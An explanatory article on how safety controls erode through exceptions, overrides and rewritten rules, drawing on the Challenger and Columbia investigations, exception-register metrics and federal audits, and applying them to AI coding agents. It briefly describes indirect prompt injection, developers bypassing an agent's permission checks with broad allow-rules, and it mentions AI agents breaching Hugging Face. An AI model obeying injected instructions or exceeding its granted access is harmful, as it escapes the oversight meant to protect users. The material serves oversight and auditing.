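# Detecting the gradual erosion of AI safety rules by the people who enforce them

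## How safety rules weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them

Companies that build or use AI systems rely partly on rules to keep those systems safe. A company may require a person to approve certain actions before a model takes them, bar the model from some kinds of data, or promise to run tests before each release. A control is any such rule, check or technical barrier meant to prevent or catch unsafe behaviour by an AI system or by the people who run it. The person who applies a control can usually also set it aside. An overseer is anyone with the authority to apply, waive or override a control, from a developer approving a single command to a company's board.

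Suppose an AI company lets its developers use a coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision. The agent must stop and ask for permission before it deletes files or contacts an outside server. That permission prompt is a control, and the developer who answers it is the overseer. A manager who switches the prompt off for one test project for two weeks has granted an exception, also called a waiver, which is permission to depart from a control for a stated case and normally for a stated time. If the prompt warns that a command looks dangerous and the developer clicks "allow" anyway, that is an override, a decision to go ahead despite a control's warning or block.

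Security teams face the same choices. Suppose a company's policy requires new security patches to be installed on every server within 30 days. Patching the payroll server would crash its software, so the head of security lets it go unpatched for 90 days, as long as the team disconnects it from the internet during that time. Disconnecting the server is a compensating control, a substitute safeguard required as a condition of the exception. If an analyst judges an alert about the server to be a false alarm and lets the activity continue, the analyst has also overridden a control.

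Every organisation has to make some exceptions and dismiss some alarms, because policies cannot foresee every case and some alarms are false. Erosion is the gradual loss of protection through many small decisions of this kind, none of which anyone saw as lowering the standard. Detecting it requires a baseline, a dated version of the rules to compare with later practice, because the change from one decision to the next is usually hard to see.

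### Three ways a control wears away

Some exceptions last because people keep renewing them. On day 90 the replacement payroll software has not arrived, so the head of security renews the exception for another 90 days. After three renewals, the server has gone about a year without patches. Nobody decided that a year was acceptable. Each time, the head of security decided only whether to allow 90 more days, and the previous 90 had gone fine.

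Overrides weaken a control through habit. A developer who carefully reads an agent's first fifty requests and finds them all harmless learns that the requests are usually harmless, and starts to read them less carefully. This decline in scrutiny is known as approval fatigue. It leaves hardly any trace, because the prompt still appears and the log still records approvals by a named person.

The text of a rule can also weaken when somebody notices, sooner or later, that nobody follows it and edits it to match what people do. "Ask before contacting any outside server" becomes "ask before contacting an unfamiliar server". Practice that broke the old rule now complies, so an auditor who checks it against the current text will find nothing wrong. AI companies also revise their published safety frameworks, the policies in which they state which model capabilities count as dangerous and what they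 will do about them. Researchers have begun to count the material changes that companies leave out of their own accounts of these revisions.

In practice the three happen together. A long record of exceptions is a good argument for rewriting the rule, and a reviewer who has approved the same departure forty times is unlikely to object.

### The Challenger launch decision

The best-known study of this process concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster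 Became a Case Study*.

NASA's managers followed every launch rule the agency had before the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan reported in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), a shorter account of the research, called the disaster "a mistake, not misconduct". A presidential commission had blamed managers, and the public came to believe that officials had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan suspected the same until she read the original documents in the National Archives. The Thiokol engineers who objected the night before the launch had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with known damage to the seals.

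Her book breaks the history into a repeated cycle. A shuttle comes back with a sign of danger, such as a scorched O-ring. Engineers formally acknowledge the problem, review the evidence, and record an official decision that the risk is acceptable. Then the next shuttle flies. Nothing in that sequence looks reckless, and a well-run safety programme would include most of the same steps.

The original design allowed for no O-ring damage. When the first damage appeared, the engineers concluded that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the damage. From then on, reviewers judged new damage against what the last review had accepted instead of against the design standard. If reviewers accept 10% more damage each time, the tolerance after ten reviews is 2.6 times what it was at the start, though no single reviewer approved more than a 10% increase. Vaughan thought the first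 acceptance mattered most, and one manager told her that "you can't go back" after it.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, a process in which people first read some information as a sign of danger and then, in official decisions, reinterpret it as acceptable and normal. The "deviance" was a technical departure from the boosters' expected performance. The people who normalized it were conforming to the rules and habits of their workplace, though the term is easy to misread as accusing them of breaking rules.

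The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time than they seem now. Bad flights alternated with clean ones. A launch in January 1985, after three nights of extraordinary cold, produced the worst damage up to then, but the engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and thought such weather unlikely to return. By mid-1985 erosion was appearing on every flight, but even this reassured them, because they had adopted a new procedure for positioning the rings that they knew would make erosion more likely. In any such case, it is hard to judge whether insiders could have recognised a warning without hindsight. This includes the warnings that came before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

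Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, explains why people higher up did not step in. It is the way an organisation's division of labour, layers of management and reporting formats keep information from the people who need it, without anyone intending to hide anything. This happened during the launch teleconference, which linked three sites by telephone. At one point the Thiokol group in Utah went off the line to confer. While they were away, people at the other two sites assumed the launch was off, and the senior NASA official on the call began listing whom to phone to cancel it. The Utah engineers did not know this. When their managers came back on the line and recommended launch, the engineers who still objected stayed silent, and the other sites never learned of their objections.

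Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives a history of foam strikes that closely matches that of the O-rings. The board, whose inquiry Vaughan joined, compared NASA's record of past anomalies to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to take in ever larger departures from the design. It also described structural secrecy, though not by that name. Each level of NASA's pre-flight review shortened what it received from the level below, leaving out the doubts.

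All three kinds of erosion appear in these two histories. NASA waived its O-ring requirements so that flights could continue with minor damage, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts. Reviewers approved the same problems before launches until approval was routine. Officials also moved the booster joint from the most serious risk category to a lower one, then closed the problem out of the tracking system a month before the Challenger accident. After a large foam strike in October 2002, managers set a deadline for corrective action, then postponed it until after STS-107, which was Columbia's last flight.

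The board insisted that individuals remain accountable for their decisions. One can accept this and still agree with Vaughan that an investigator looking for rule-breakers at NASA would have found very little. A chart comparing accepted damage over time with the original design might have exposed the problem. The board found that even after Challenger, NASA had no systematic procedure for tracking trends, and that its engineers had examined foam strikes one at a time.

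### Pressure from above, habits below

Vaughan shows how one group gradually persuaded itself to accept more risk. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen asked why practice so often moves in that direction. He argued that people have some freedom in how they do their jobs and use it to experiment. Management rewards whatever saves money, and workers prefer whatever saves effort. Each experiment may be random, but these two pressures determine which ones last, and practice moves towards the boundary beyond which accidents happen. Nobody knows exactly where that boundary is, so Rasmussen's diagram has a second line for where people believe it to be, as the engineering blog Surfing Complexity points out in *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021).

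Rasmussen also argued that backups make erosion harder to detect. Designers of dangerous systems install several layers of protection so that one failure cannot cause a disaster. Losing one layer therefore has no visible effect, and a person who skips a check cannot tell whether the other layers are still sound. Rasmussen expected such defences to "degenerate systematically through time" under steady cost pressure.

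A third account came from a military accident in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Almost two years of investigation produced no culprit. To explain the accident, Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, introduced the term "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* for the slow separation of practice from written procedure. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes the four stages of his theory. First, planners write elaborate procedures for the worst case. People follow them and find that ordinary days rarely require so much. Each unit then trims the procedure to suit its own work, which goes well for a long time. Finally, a rare event forces the units to depend on one another, and each unit assumes that the others are still following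 the written version.

Snook adds that last assumption, and AI companies could easily make it. For example, developers might approve an agent's commands quickly because they know an automated monitor watches for dangerous ones. The team that runs the monitor, tired of false alarms, might raise its alert threshold because it knows a human approves every command. Each change is sensible given the written policy, but together they leave nobody checking the commands carefully.

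### What a clean record is worth

People who relax a control can usually argue that nothing has gone wrong so far. Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. We can calculate how much evidence of safety that record provided.

If every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, independent of the others, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with such a record at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. A perfect record over 24 flights is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 11.7%, or more than one flight in nine.

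A shortcut is to take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right side is very close to −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well once n passes 30 or so (at 24 it gives 12.5%, slightly too high). *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. Showing with the same confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean trials, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

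It also helps to turn the question round and ask how often a 24-flight clean run would occur at different true failure rates.

| True chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

People held both of the estimates in the top two rows at the time. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a *Florida Today* report that managers had put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and engineers at nearer 1 in 100. These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but 24 successful flights were barely enough evidence to tell them apart. Both were far too low. NASA later recalculated the risk using 30 years of flight experience, and the newspaper gave the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. On those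 figures, NASA was lucky to get through 24 flights unharmed, since the chance of doing so was about 7%. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found no appreciable improvement in safety over the first 25 flights, and large improvements only after the accidents had exposed their causes.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent. A team that has let one run 1,000 commands without review, and has seen no harm, can rule out a rate of harmful commands above roughly 3 in 1,000. If the agent runs 10,000 commands a week, up to about 30 of them could still be harmful.

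The true failure rate may be higher than even the 3/n limit, because the limit assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. A count of zero depends partly on how well people looked, and the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. The limit also assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones, an assumption that failed for Challenger, which launched in colder weather than any previous shuttle flight.

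Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown without a disaster, but some flights had returned with damaged seals. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission, complained in an appendix to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that officials had treated these flights as evidence of safety, when the damage was evidence that the design did not work as expected. Surviving the first shot in Russian roulette, he wrote, is little comfort for the next. The Columbia board later objected to the comparison, because a person playing Russian roulette knows about the bullet and NASA's staff sincerely believed they had understood the problem. The board was right about what the staff believed, but Feynman's point about the evidence still holds.

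### When departing from the rule is the safe thing to do

Departing from a written rule can help keep a system safe, though every departure described so far has looked like the start of a slide. Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people keep complex systems running as conditions change, make a strong case for this. Written rules are always incomplete, so skilled workers fill the gaps and adjust to situations no one foresaw when writing the rule, and this is often why the system stays safe. Rasmussen himself observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power plants, and that operators' violations tend to be quite rational given their workload and time constraints. Civil servants who want to bring an office to a halt without striking do it by working exactly to rule.

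A count of departures from the rules cannot measure erosion. Vaughan listed several reasons why people break rules: a rule may be too complicated, too new, too vague, irrelevant to the task, or in conflict with what people on the spot understand to be safe. The list did not include recklessness. Tightening the rules after every accident can also backfire. Bisbey argues that the longer procedure fits daily work even worse than the old one, so the drift starts again.

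The evidence is also limited because, as Bisbey notes, everything then known about practical drift came from studying accidents after the fact. Nobody has counted the organisations whose practice moved just as far from the written rules and came to no harm, or became safer. The accident studies show that drift can lead to disaster, but not how often it does.

Answering the objection requires a second category, adaptation, which means changing a rule or practice openly, for stated reasons, and after assessing the effect on protection. If the security team concludes that the payroll server is safer isolated than patched, tests the isolation, writes down why, and changes the policy for machines of that kind, it has adapted. If the team instead renews the server's exception a fourth time because the first three renewals caused no trouble, that is erosion, even though the server may be in the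 same condition in both cases.

NASA is hard to classify under this distinction. Its engineers discussed the O-rings in formal reviews and gave reasons backed by data, which looks like adaptation. But they assessed each flight's damage against the damage they had already accepted, so they never added up the total. An assessment has to go back to the baseline and include every change made since. If the baseline itself turns out to be wrong, as a 30-day limit for patches might, the organisation can set a new one, provided it dates and explains the change and keeps the old version for comparison.

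### The same argument about AI products

In a 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that sell AI products. Willison (2025) quotes the essay at length and endorses it in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Vendors still let model output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so vendors and their customers lower their guard or drop human oversight, because "it worked last time". They take the lack of a successful attack as proof of security.

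Rehberger's warning about clean records is, if anything, too mild. The 3/n rule assumes that failures occur at random, as they might with a rubber seal, but an attacker can wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing. So a year without a successful injection may mean only that no competent attacker has tried.

The comparison with NASA is looser on standards. NASA had a written design requirement and moved away from it step by step. A vendor that gave its agent sweeping permissions on the first day may have made a bad decision, but it had no stricter practice to drift from. Rehberger's diagnosis fits best where there is evidence that a company or developer relaxed a rule it once had.

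Simon Willison, the programmer who publicised the essay, offers such a case himself. DustyCloud's *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes the "golden rule" he once set for AI-written code, that he would not commit any he could not explain to somebody else. About a year later he wrote that, as coding agents grew more reliable, he had stopped reviewing every line, even in production software. He made the change openly and gave a fair reason, since the agents had improved. But the passage gives no figure for what the skipped reviews would have caught, so it is hard to say whether he adapted or his standard eroded. A developer inside a company who stopped reading the code in the same way would probably leave no record of it.

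## Recording exceptions and tracking how long they last

Exceptions are easier to track than overrides or habits because one person usually has to request them and another has to approve them. That exchange can leave a record of the date, both names and the reason. An investigator with a few hundred such records can work out how many exceptions are open, how old they are and how often overseers renew them. These figures mean little without a fixed set of rules to compare them with, so the investigator starts by establishing that baseline.

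### Writing the baseline down

A usable baseline is a dated list of controls. Each entry gives the control's exact wording, the person who owns it, and the state it should be in, described precisely enough for someone else to check. Describing the state takes the most work. It has to be more specific than "developers should supervise the agent closely", which nobody can check. A better example is "no settings file on a developer's machine lets the agent contact an outside server without asking", because a script can read the files every night and list the machines that fail.

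The US government keeps a baseline of this kind for its office software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of mandatory settings for Microsoft 365, and its order *BOD 25-01* requires civilian federal agencies to adopt them. Each agency must send CISA an inventory of its installations, naming the office that owns each one, and update it every year. It must also run ScubaGear, a program that compares the settings in force with the list. Agencies either report the results to CISA automatically or upload them by hand once a quarter.

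Every setting has an identifier that ends in a version number, such as MS.EXO.1.1v2, so an auditor can see which version of a rule a system passed. CISA uses "shall" for mandatory settings and "should" for recommended ones, so changing one word can remove an obligation.

The people whose work the baseline measures should not be able to alter past versions of it. One way to prevent this is to keep the list in a system that allows additions but no deletions, and to give a cryptographic hash of each version to someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing even one letter of the document changes the string. If the team later edits last year's list, the auditor can recompute the hash and see that it no longer matches.

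CISA's guidance also automatically removes from scope any baseline that CISA does not update within a year, so agencies no longer have to meet it. This may spare agencies from following outdated settings, but a protection can also lapse because nobody had time to update it, without anyone deciding to drop it. It is safer to keep a safety control in force until a named person signs off on its removal.

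### What an exception record should contain

When a Virginia state agency cannot meet the state's security standard, it fills in the *COV Security Standard Exception Request Form* (2024) from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA). COV stands for the Commonwealth of Virginia. The table shows the form's main fields, filled in for the unpatched payroll server, with one row added at the end.

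| Field | Entry for the payroll server |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Install security patches within 30 days |
| Systems affected | One payroll server |
| Reason | The patch crashes the payroll software |
| Plan for complying | Replace the software, with tasks, dates and names |
| Compensating control | Disconnect the server from the internet |
| Remaining risk | An intruder already inside the network could still reach it |
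| End date | Day 90 |
| Approval | One signature accepting the risk, another granting the exception |
| Renewal history (not on Virginia's form) | First granted on day 0; no renewals so far |

In Virginia, the head of the agency requesting an exception signs to accept the risk, and the state's chief information security officer, who works outside the agency, approves or refuses the request. An agency can appeal a refusal to the state's chief information officer. No exception or extension can last more than a year.

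The form sets no limit on the number of extensions, though, and has no field for earlier ones. An official considering a fourth extension therefore won't know about the other three unless somebody remembers them. NASA's reviewers made a similar mistake when they compared each flight's damage with the damage they had last accepted. It would help if the form also recorded the date of the first grant, the number of renewals, and the total time so far. A request for another 90 days is harder to approve when the official can see that it would bring the total to 450 days without a patch.

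An end date also does little unless somebody acts when it arrives. Under the University of North Carolina's *Technology Security Exception*, the security office starts a review on that date. It checks whether the planned repair happened, considers whether the team needs an extension, and looks for further compensating controls. Kansas's information security office, KISO, grants an extension only after a new risk assessment and a new justification.

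The university's procedure also requires a team to request an exception for any vulnerability it expects to leave unfixed past the deadline, even if it has already planned the repair. The deadline is 30 days for important systems that face the internet and 90 days for most others. The requirement closes a common gap, since a repair can otherwise be "in progress" for a year without being recorded as an exception.

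### Finding the exceptions nobody recorded

A register of exceptions lists only those that people requested. To find unrecorded exceptions, an investigator compares each system's actual state with the baseline, lists every departure, and removes those covered by an approval for the same control, system and date.

Suppose a company has 400 developer machines, and its register lists 22 approved exceptions to the permission prompt on its coding agent. A scan finds the prompt switched off on 60 machines, of which 18 match an approval. The other 42 are unrecorded, so the register includes less than a third of the actual exceptions. Four of the 22 approvals are not in use, and the company can close them.

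A scan will miss a prompt that someone switched off on Monday and restored on Friday. Logs can reveal such changes if they record each session that ran without permission checks, or each use of an emergency account. The investigator then checks whether each event was covered by an approval in force at the time.

Scanning tools can also leave gaps in the record of exceptions. CISA lets senior agency officials accept the risk of departing from a mandatory setting, but requires agencies to identify and explain each departure in the output of its scanning tool, ScubaGear. If an agency tells ScubaGear to skip a check, the report still lists it in grey, marked "Omitted". According to CISA's *ScubaGear Configuration File*, the program prints a warning when the agency gives no reason for the omission, but an end date is optional. Users can also turn off the warnings about unexplained failed checks.

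Other tools leave more out of their reports. One is OpenSCAP, a program that checks whether computers comply with a security policy. According to a request in Red Hat's issue tracker, if a customer disables a check, the report omits it instead of marking it as skipped. A reader can distinguish such a waiver from a check that never existed only by counting the checks in the report and comparing the total with the baseline.

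AI coding agents make it easy to create exceptions that nobody else knows about. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the developer for permission before it runs a shell command, a typed instruction that can do almost anything on a computer. A developer who tires of the prompts can write an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets commands of a certain type run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

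Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command to an interpreter such as Python. These permissions are nearly equivalent, because a Python program can also delete files or contact an outside server. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the percentages are of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed almost anything; otherwise, about half had.

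Compared with Virginia's form, an allow-rule records little beyond the scope of the exception. It need not give a reason or an end date, and the developer who benefits from it is usually also the person who approved it. Some of these developers may run the agent in a disposable environment where it can do little damage, which would be a reasonable compensating control, but the figures do not separate them from the rest. Anthropic published the figures, alongside an experiment on how well people review prompts, to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress how often users avoid prompts. The figures are still better evidence than a survey because they measure what users did.

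The automated check, called auto mode, complicates the search for exceptions. While it is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow-rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A company therefore needs to scan both settings files and running sessions, because the first scan would include exceptions that are not currently in force and the second would miss exceptions that a user could restore by switching modes.

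An incomplete record led NASA to underestimate a risk in the shuttle program. After a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank in October 2002, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area on the next flight. The calculation left out several known losses and ignored flights for which NASA had no pictures of the area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked for a review of all launch images, which revealed two losses that NASA had never noticed. The board concluded that foam had come off that area on about 10% of missions, ten times the rate the safety office's estimate implied.

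Auditors also find known weaknesses that nobody has documented. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration told the Internal Revenue Service to complete remediation plans or formal risk decisions for configuration weaknesses that were already overdue. It is hard to say how common such informal exceptions are across industry. Barracuda's *Security exceptions are increasing cybersecurity risk, survey finds* describes a survey of 200 US security leaders in which 36% said their organisation had granted exceptions through an informal workaround. Replica Cyber, which sells a secure platform for running applications, commissioned the survey, so the figure is only a lead worth checking.

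### Measuring how long exceptions last

With a reasonably complete register, an investigator can calculate six measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Number open | Exceptions in force today, including overdue ones |
| Age | Days since the first grant, counting through every renewal |
| Share overdue | Open exceptions past their end date without a renewal, divided by all open exceptions |
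| Renewal rate | Exceptions extended at their end date, divided by all that reached it |
| Repeat exceptions | Exceptions to the same control within a year, from any team |
| Survival curve | Share of exceptions still open after each successive end date |

The renewal rate has a large effect on the other measures. Suppose a company grants 10 exceptions a month, each for 90 days, or about three months. If overseers renew none of them, 30 are open at any time. If they instead renew a share r of the exceptions that reach each end date, the open exceptions include all 30 from the latest three months, 30r from the three months before, 30r² from the three months before that, and so on, for a total of 30/(1 − r).

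The share of exceptions still open after four end dates, about a year after the first grant, is r⁴.

| Renewal rate | Number open in the long run | Average life of an exception | Still open after four end dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 90 days | 0% |
| 50% | 60 | 180 days | 6% |
| 80% | 150 | 450 days | 41% |

An overseer who refuses one renewal request in five may feel fairly strict. But the company ends up with 150 open exceptions, five times as many as it would have without renewals, and about 61 of them are more than a year old. If the overseer refused half the requests, the company would have 60 open exceptions, and about 4 would be more than a year old.

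The number of open exceptions can also mislead, because it takes a long time to level off. A company that starts with no exceptions and renews 80% will have about 89 open after one year, 125 after two and 140 after three. A manager who saw the count rise from 89 to 125 might conclude that overseers had become more lenient during the second year, even though they had been equally lenient from the start. The renewal rate gives a much earlier warning, because it would have been 80% from the first quarter in which exceptions reached their end dates.

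The renewal rate can also be misleading, because it can fall when people stop doing the paperwork. Suppose 20 exceptions reach their end date. The team closes 8, renews 6, and does nothing about the other 6, which stay in force. The renewal rate is only 30%, but 60% of the exceptions remain in force. Any report of the renewal rate should therefore include the number of overdue exceptions.

A survival curve has to account for the many exceptions that are still open. Averaging only how long the closed ones lasted gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the exceptions that have lasted longest. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies together the survival rates for successive periods.

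Suppose a company has granted 40 exceptions, and overseers closed 20 at the first end date and renewed the other 20. Twelve of the renewed exceptions have since reached a second end date, when overseers closed 3 and renewed 9. The other 8 are still in their second term. The survival rate was 50% at the first end date and 75% (9 out of 12) at the second, so an estimated 37.5% of exceptions (0.50 × 0.75) outlast both. Dividing the 9 exceptions renewed twice by the original 40 would give 22.5%, which wrongly treats the 8 undecided exceptions as closed.

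Real survival curves may well flatten, with older exceptions more likely to be renewed than new ones. Either habit or a mix of easy and hard cases could produce this pattern. If half of a company's exceptions are easy to resolve, with a 20% chance of renewal at each end date, and half are hard, with an 80% chance, the overall renewal rate is 50% at the first end date, 68% at the second and 76% at the third. The rate rises because the easy cases tend to close first, leaving mostly hard ones, even though the overseers have not become more lenient.

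A better test for habit is to compare renewal rates at the same end date in different years. If overseers renewed 50% of last year's exceptions at their first end date and 70% of this year's, and the two groups contain similar cases, then either the overseers have changed or their circumstances have, for example because a supplier stopped issuing patches.

Repeated exceptions to the same rule often indicate a problem with the rule. If 40 of a company's 150 open exceptions concern the 30-day patching deadline for the same type of old server, the deadline may be impossible to meet on those machines, and openly changing the rule may be better than renewing 40 exceptions every quarter. An investigator can use these counts to identify the rule to examine, but not to determine whether isolating the servers is an adequate substitute for patching them on time.

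### What auditors have found in government registers

Some of the best public evidence on overdue security work comes from US federal agencies, because the law requires them to document and fix known weaknesses. Their "plans of action and milestones" list the tasks and completion dates for each repair. These plans differ from exceptions because they commit the agency to fixing a weakness rather than allowing it to remain. But the weakness stays open as long as the plan does, so an overdue plan has much the same effect as an exception past its end date.

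USDA OIG's *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026) covers all the plans in the Department of Agriculture's tracking system from October 2023 to May 2025. Inspectors found that the department's agencies were not promptly fixing vulnerabilities or recording required information such as completion dates. A plan with no completion date can never become overdue, so a department that recorded no dates could report that nothing was late. Officials blamed some of the delay on a lack of resources. The inspectors replied that the department had not set up alternative measures (roughly, compensating controls) to use until the resources arrived. The published report leaves out the counts for security reasons.

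The Social Security Administration's inspector general examined 30 open plans and 30 closed during 2024. SSA OIG's *Plans of Action and Milestones* (2025) describes deficiencies in how staff created plans, updated them each quarter and closed them. The auditors withheld the detailed numbers and did not draw a statistical sample, so readers cannot use the audit to estimate how many of the agency's plans were defective. The problems with closures still matter when calculating a survival curve, because closing a plan before the repair is finished makes the agency look faster at repairs than it is.

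Auditors at the Department of Veterans Affairs check their earlier recommendations every year. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) contains 19 recommendations, and VA OIG says only two were new. The auditors closed six earlier ones. If the remaining 17 all carried over from the previous audit, then 23 were open at the start of the year and 74% of them were still open at the end, which is close to the 80% renewal rate in the example above.

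The department rejected the recommendations and argued, MeriTalk reported, that the audit did not fully reflect the current state of its security program. According to FedScoop, it also said it had cut the number of remediation plans more than a year old by 93% in fiscal 2025. Both sets of figures could be right, since a department can clear many small plans and still leave the large problems unsolved. But the 93% drop needs a breakdown before it counts as evidence of better security, because staff may have repaired the weaknesses, merged duplicate plans, formally accepted the risk, or closed old plans and opened new ones. Each of these would lower the figure, but only repairs would remove the weaknesses. The public accounts give no sign that the department manipulated the number.

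### The space shuttle's waivers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published the kind of counts that the federal audits withheld. NASA kept a list of 5,396 hazards on the shuttle, and 4,222 of them involved parts whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. More than three-quarters of those, 3,233, had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part on the list.

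Some of these waivers were unavoidable, because nobody can build a spacecraft with a backup for every part. The stronger evidence of neglect is that NASA had left over 1,160 waivers, more than 36% of the total, unreviewed for ten years. Each was a decision to accept a possibly fatal risk. Managers would have struggled to review them anyway, because only the most expert users could operate the waiver section of the database.

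The original decisions may also have been poor. In 1988, a committee reviewing NASA's risk management after the Challenger accident found few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers. It thought the written justifications leaned towards proving that the design was safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence that it wasn't.

After the Columbia accident, NASA spent two years reviewing every waiver of the shuttle's engineering and safety requirements, a broader group than the board had counted. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reported that the total fell from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands of the old waivers covered parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned, or procedures that no longer applied. Others were duplicates, and a single type of problem could generate hundreds of waivers.

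The earlier count of waivers had exaggerated the number of separate dangers, so the 90% drop did not mean the shuttle had become 90% safer. But the excess waivers were still harmful because they hid the ones that mattered. A team that examined the program after a 1999 engine malfunction had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made "the risks accepted for launch invisible" to managers.

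NASA had already purged its waivers once, after the Challenger accident. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 had been there since that purge, which suggests that clearing out old waivers did little to change how NASA handled the ones it kept. The board therefore recommended moving these decisions to an independent engineering authority with control over all technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

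### How exceptions disappear from the figures

Once managers have a target for open or ageing exceptions, staff can meet it without fixing anything, and without being dishonest. For example, under a one-year cap, a team may close an exception on day 365 and file a new one the next morning because the software has no other way to continue it.

Closing an exception and reopening it resets its age to zero and counts as a closure instead of a renewal. In the example with an 80% renewal rate, suppose that half of the continuing exceptions are closed and reopened. The reported renewal rate drops to 40%, which looks like an improvement, but the number open stays at 150 and the number of apparently new exceptions rises from 10 a month to 30. A sudden fall in renewals alongside a jump in new requests is therefore a reason to investigate. The investigator can match exceptions by control and system,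 and treat a new one that begins soon after an old one ends as a renewal.

A team can also close an exception by declaring the problem fixed when it is not. To catch this, the Department of Agriculture's written procedure calls for monthly reviews of closed plans, and staff are supposed to reopen any that lack sufficient evidence.

Widening an exception reduces protection without changing the number of exceptions. For example, the payroll server's exception might be widened to cover all 40 "finance servers", or a developer might replace an allow-rule for one test script with a rule for every Python command. VITA's *IT Security Exception and Exemptions Policy Template* partly addresses this by requiring applicants to state the scope as a quantity. Multiplying that quantity by the duration gives a better measure than counting exceptions. One server without patches for 90 days amounts to 90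 server-days, and 40 servers amount to 3,600. The measure works less well for allow-rules, because the commands that a broad rule permits are hard to count.

Turning an exception into policy removes it from the figures most completely. If the company rewrites its patching rule to read "within 30 days, except for finance servers", the exception for those 40 machines disappears from the register and the compliance rate goes up. The company can catch this by reporting compliance with both the dated baseline and the current rule.

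A version history lets readers check whether even a small change mattered. The one attached to Virginia's template shows that in 2010 somebody removed the word "Temporary" throughout the document, including from the name of its "Temporary Exception Request Form". The one-year limit remained, so the edit probably made little practical difference.

In a far more serious case, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA came to accept foam damage to its space shuttles. The agency at first handled significant foam damage as an "in-flight anomaly", a formal problem that a project team had to resolve. After a flight in December 1990, NASA closed one such anomaly as "not a safety-of-flight concern" and began to treat foam damage as a matter for maintenance between missions. In March 1992, NASA for the first time launched a shuttle before engineers had closed the foam anomaly from the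 previous flight. A hazard report that year called foam loss an "accepted risk". In 1993, reviewers closed two more anomalies partly because the damage was "in family", meaning within the range they had seen before.

In October 2002, managers classified a major foam loss as an "action", a lesser category than an anomaly. The program's rules did not require anyone to discuss open actions at the review before Columbia's last launch, and a count of open anomalies that day would not have included the foam loss.

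## Reading override and alert-dismissal rates

An exception usually leaves a form or a line in a settings file, but an override may take a single click. A large company's developers and security analysts can make thousands of overrides a month, too many to examine one by one. Investigators therefore tend to start with a rate, such as the share of warnings that people overrode. A rate is easy to calculate, but a careless team and a careful one can have the same rate.

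### What to count

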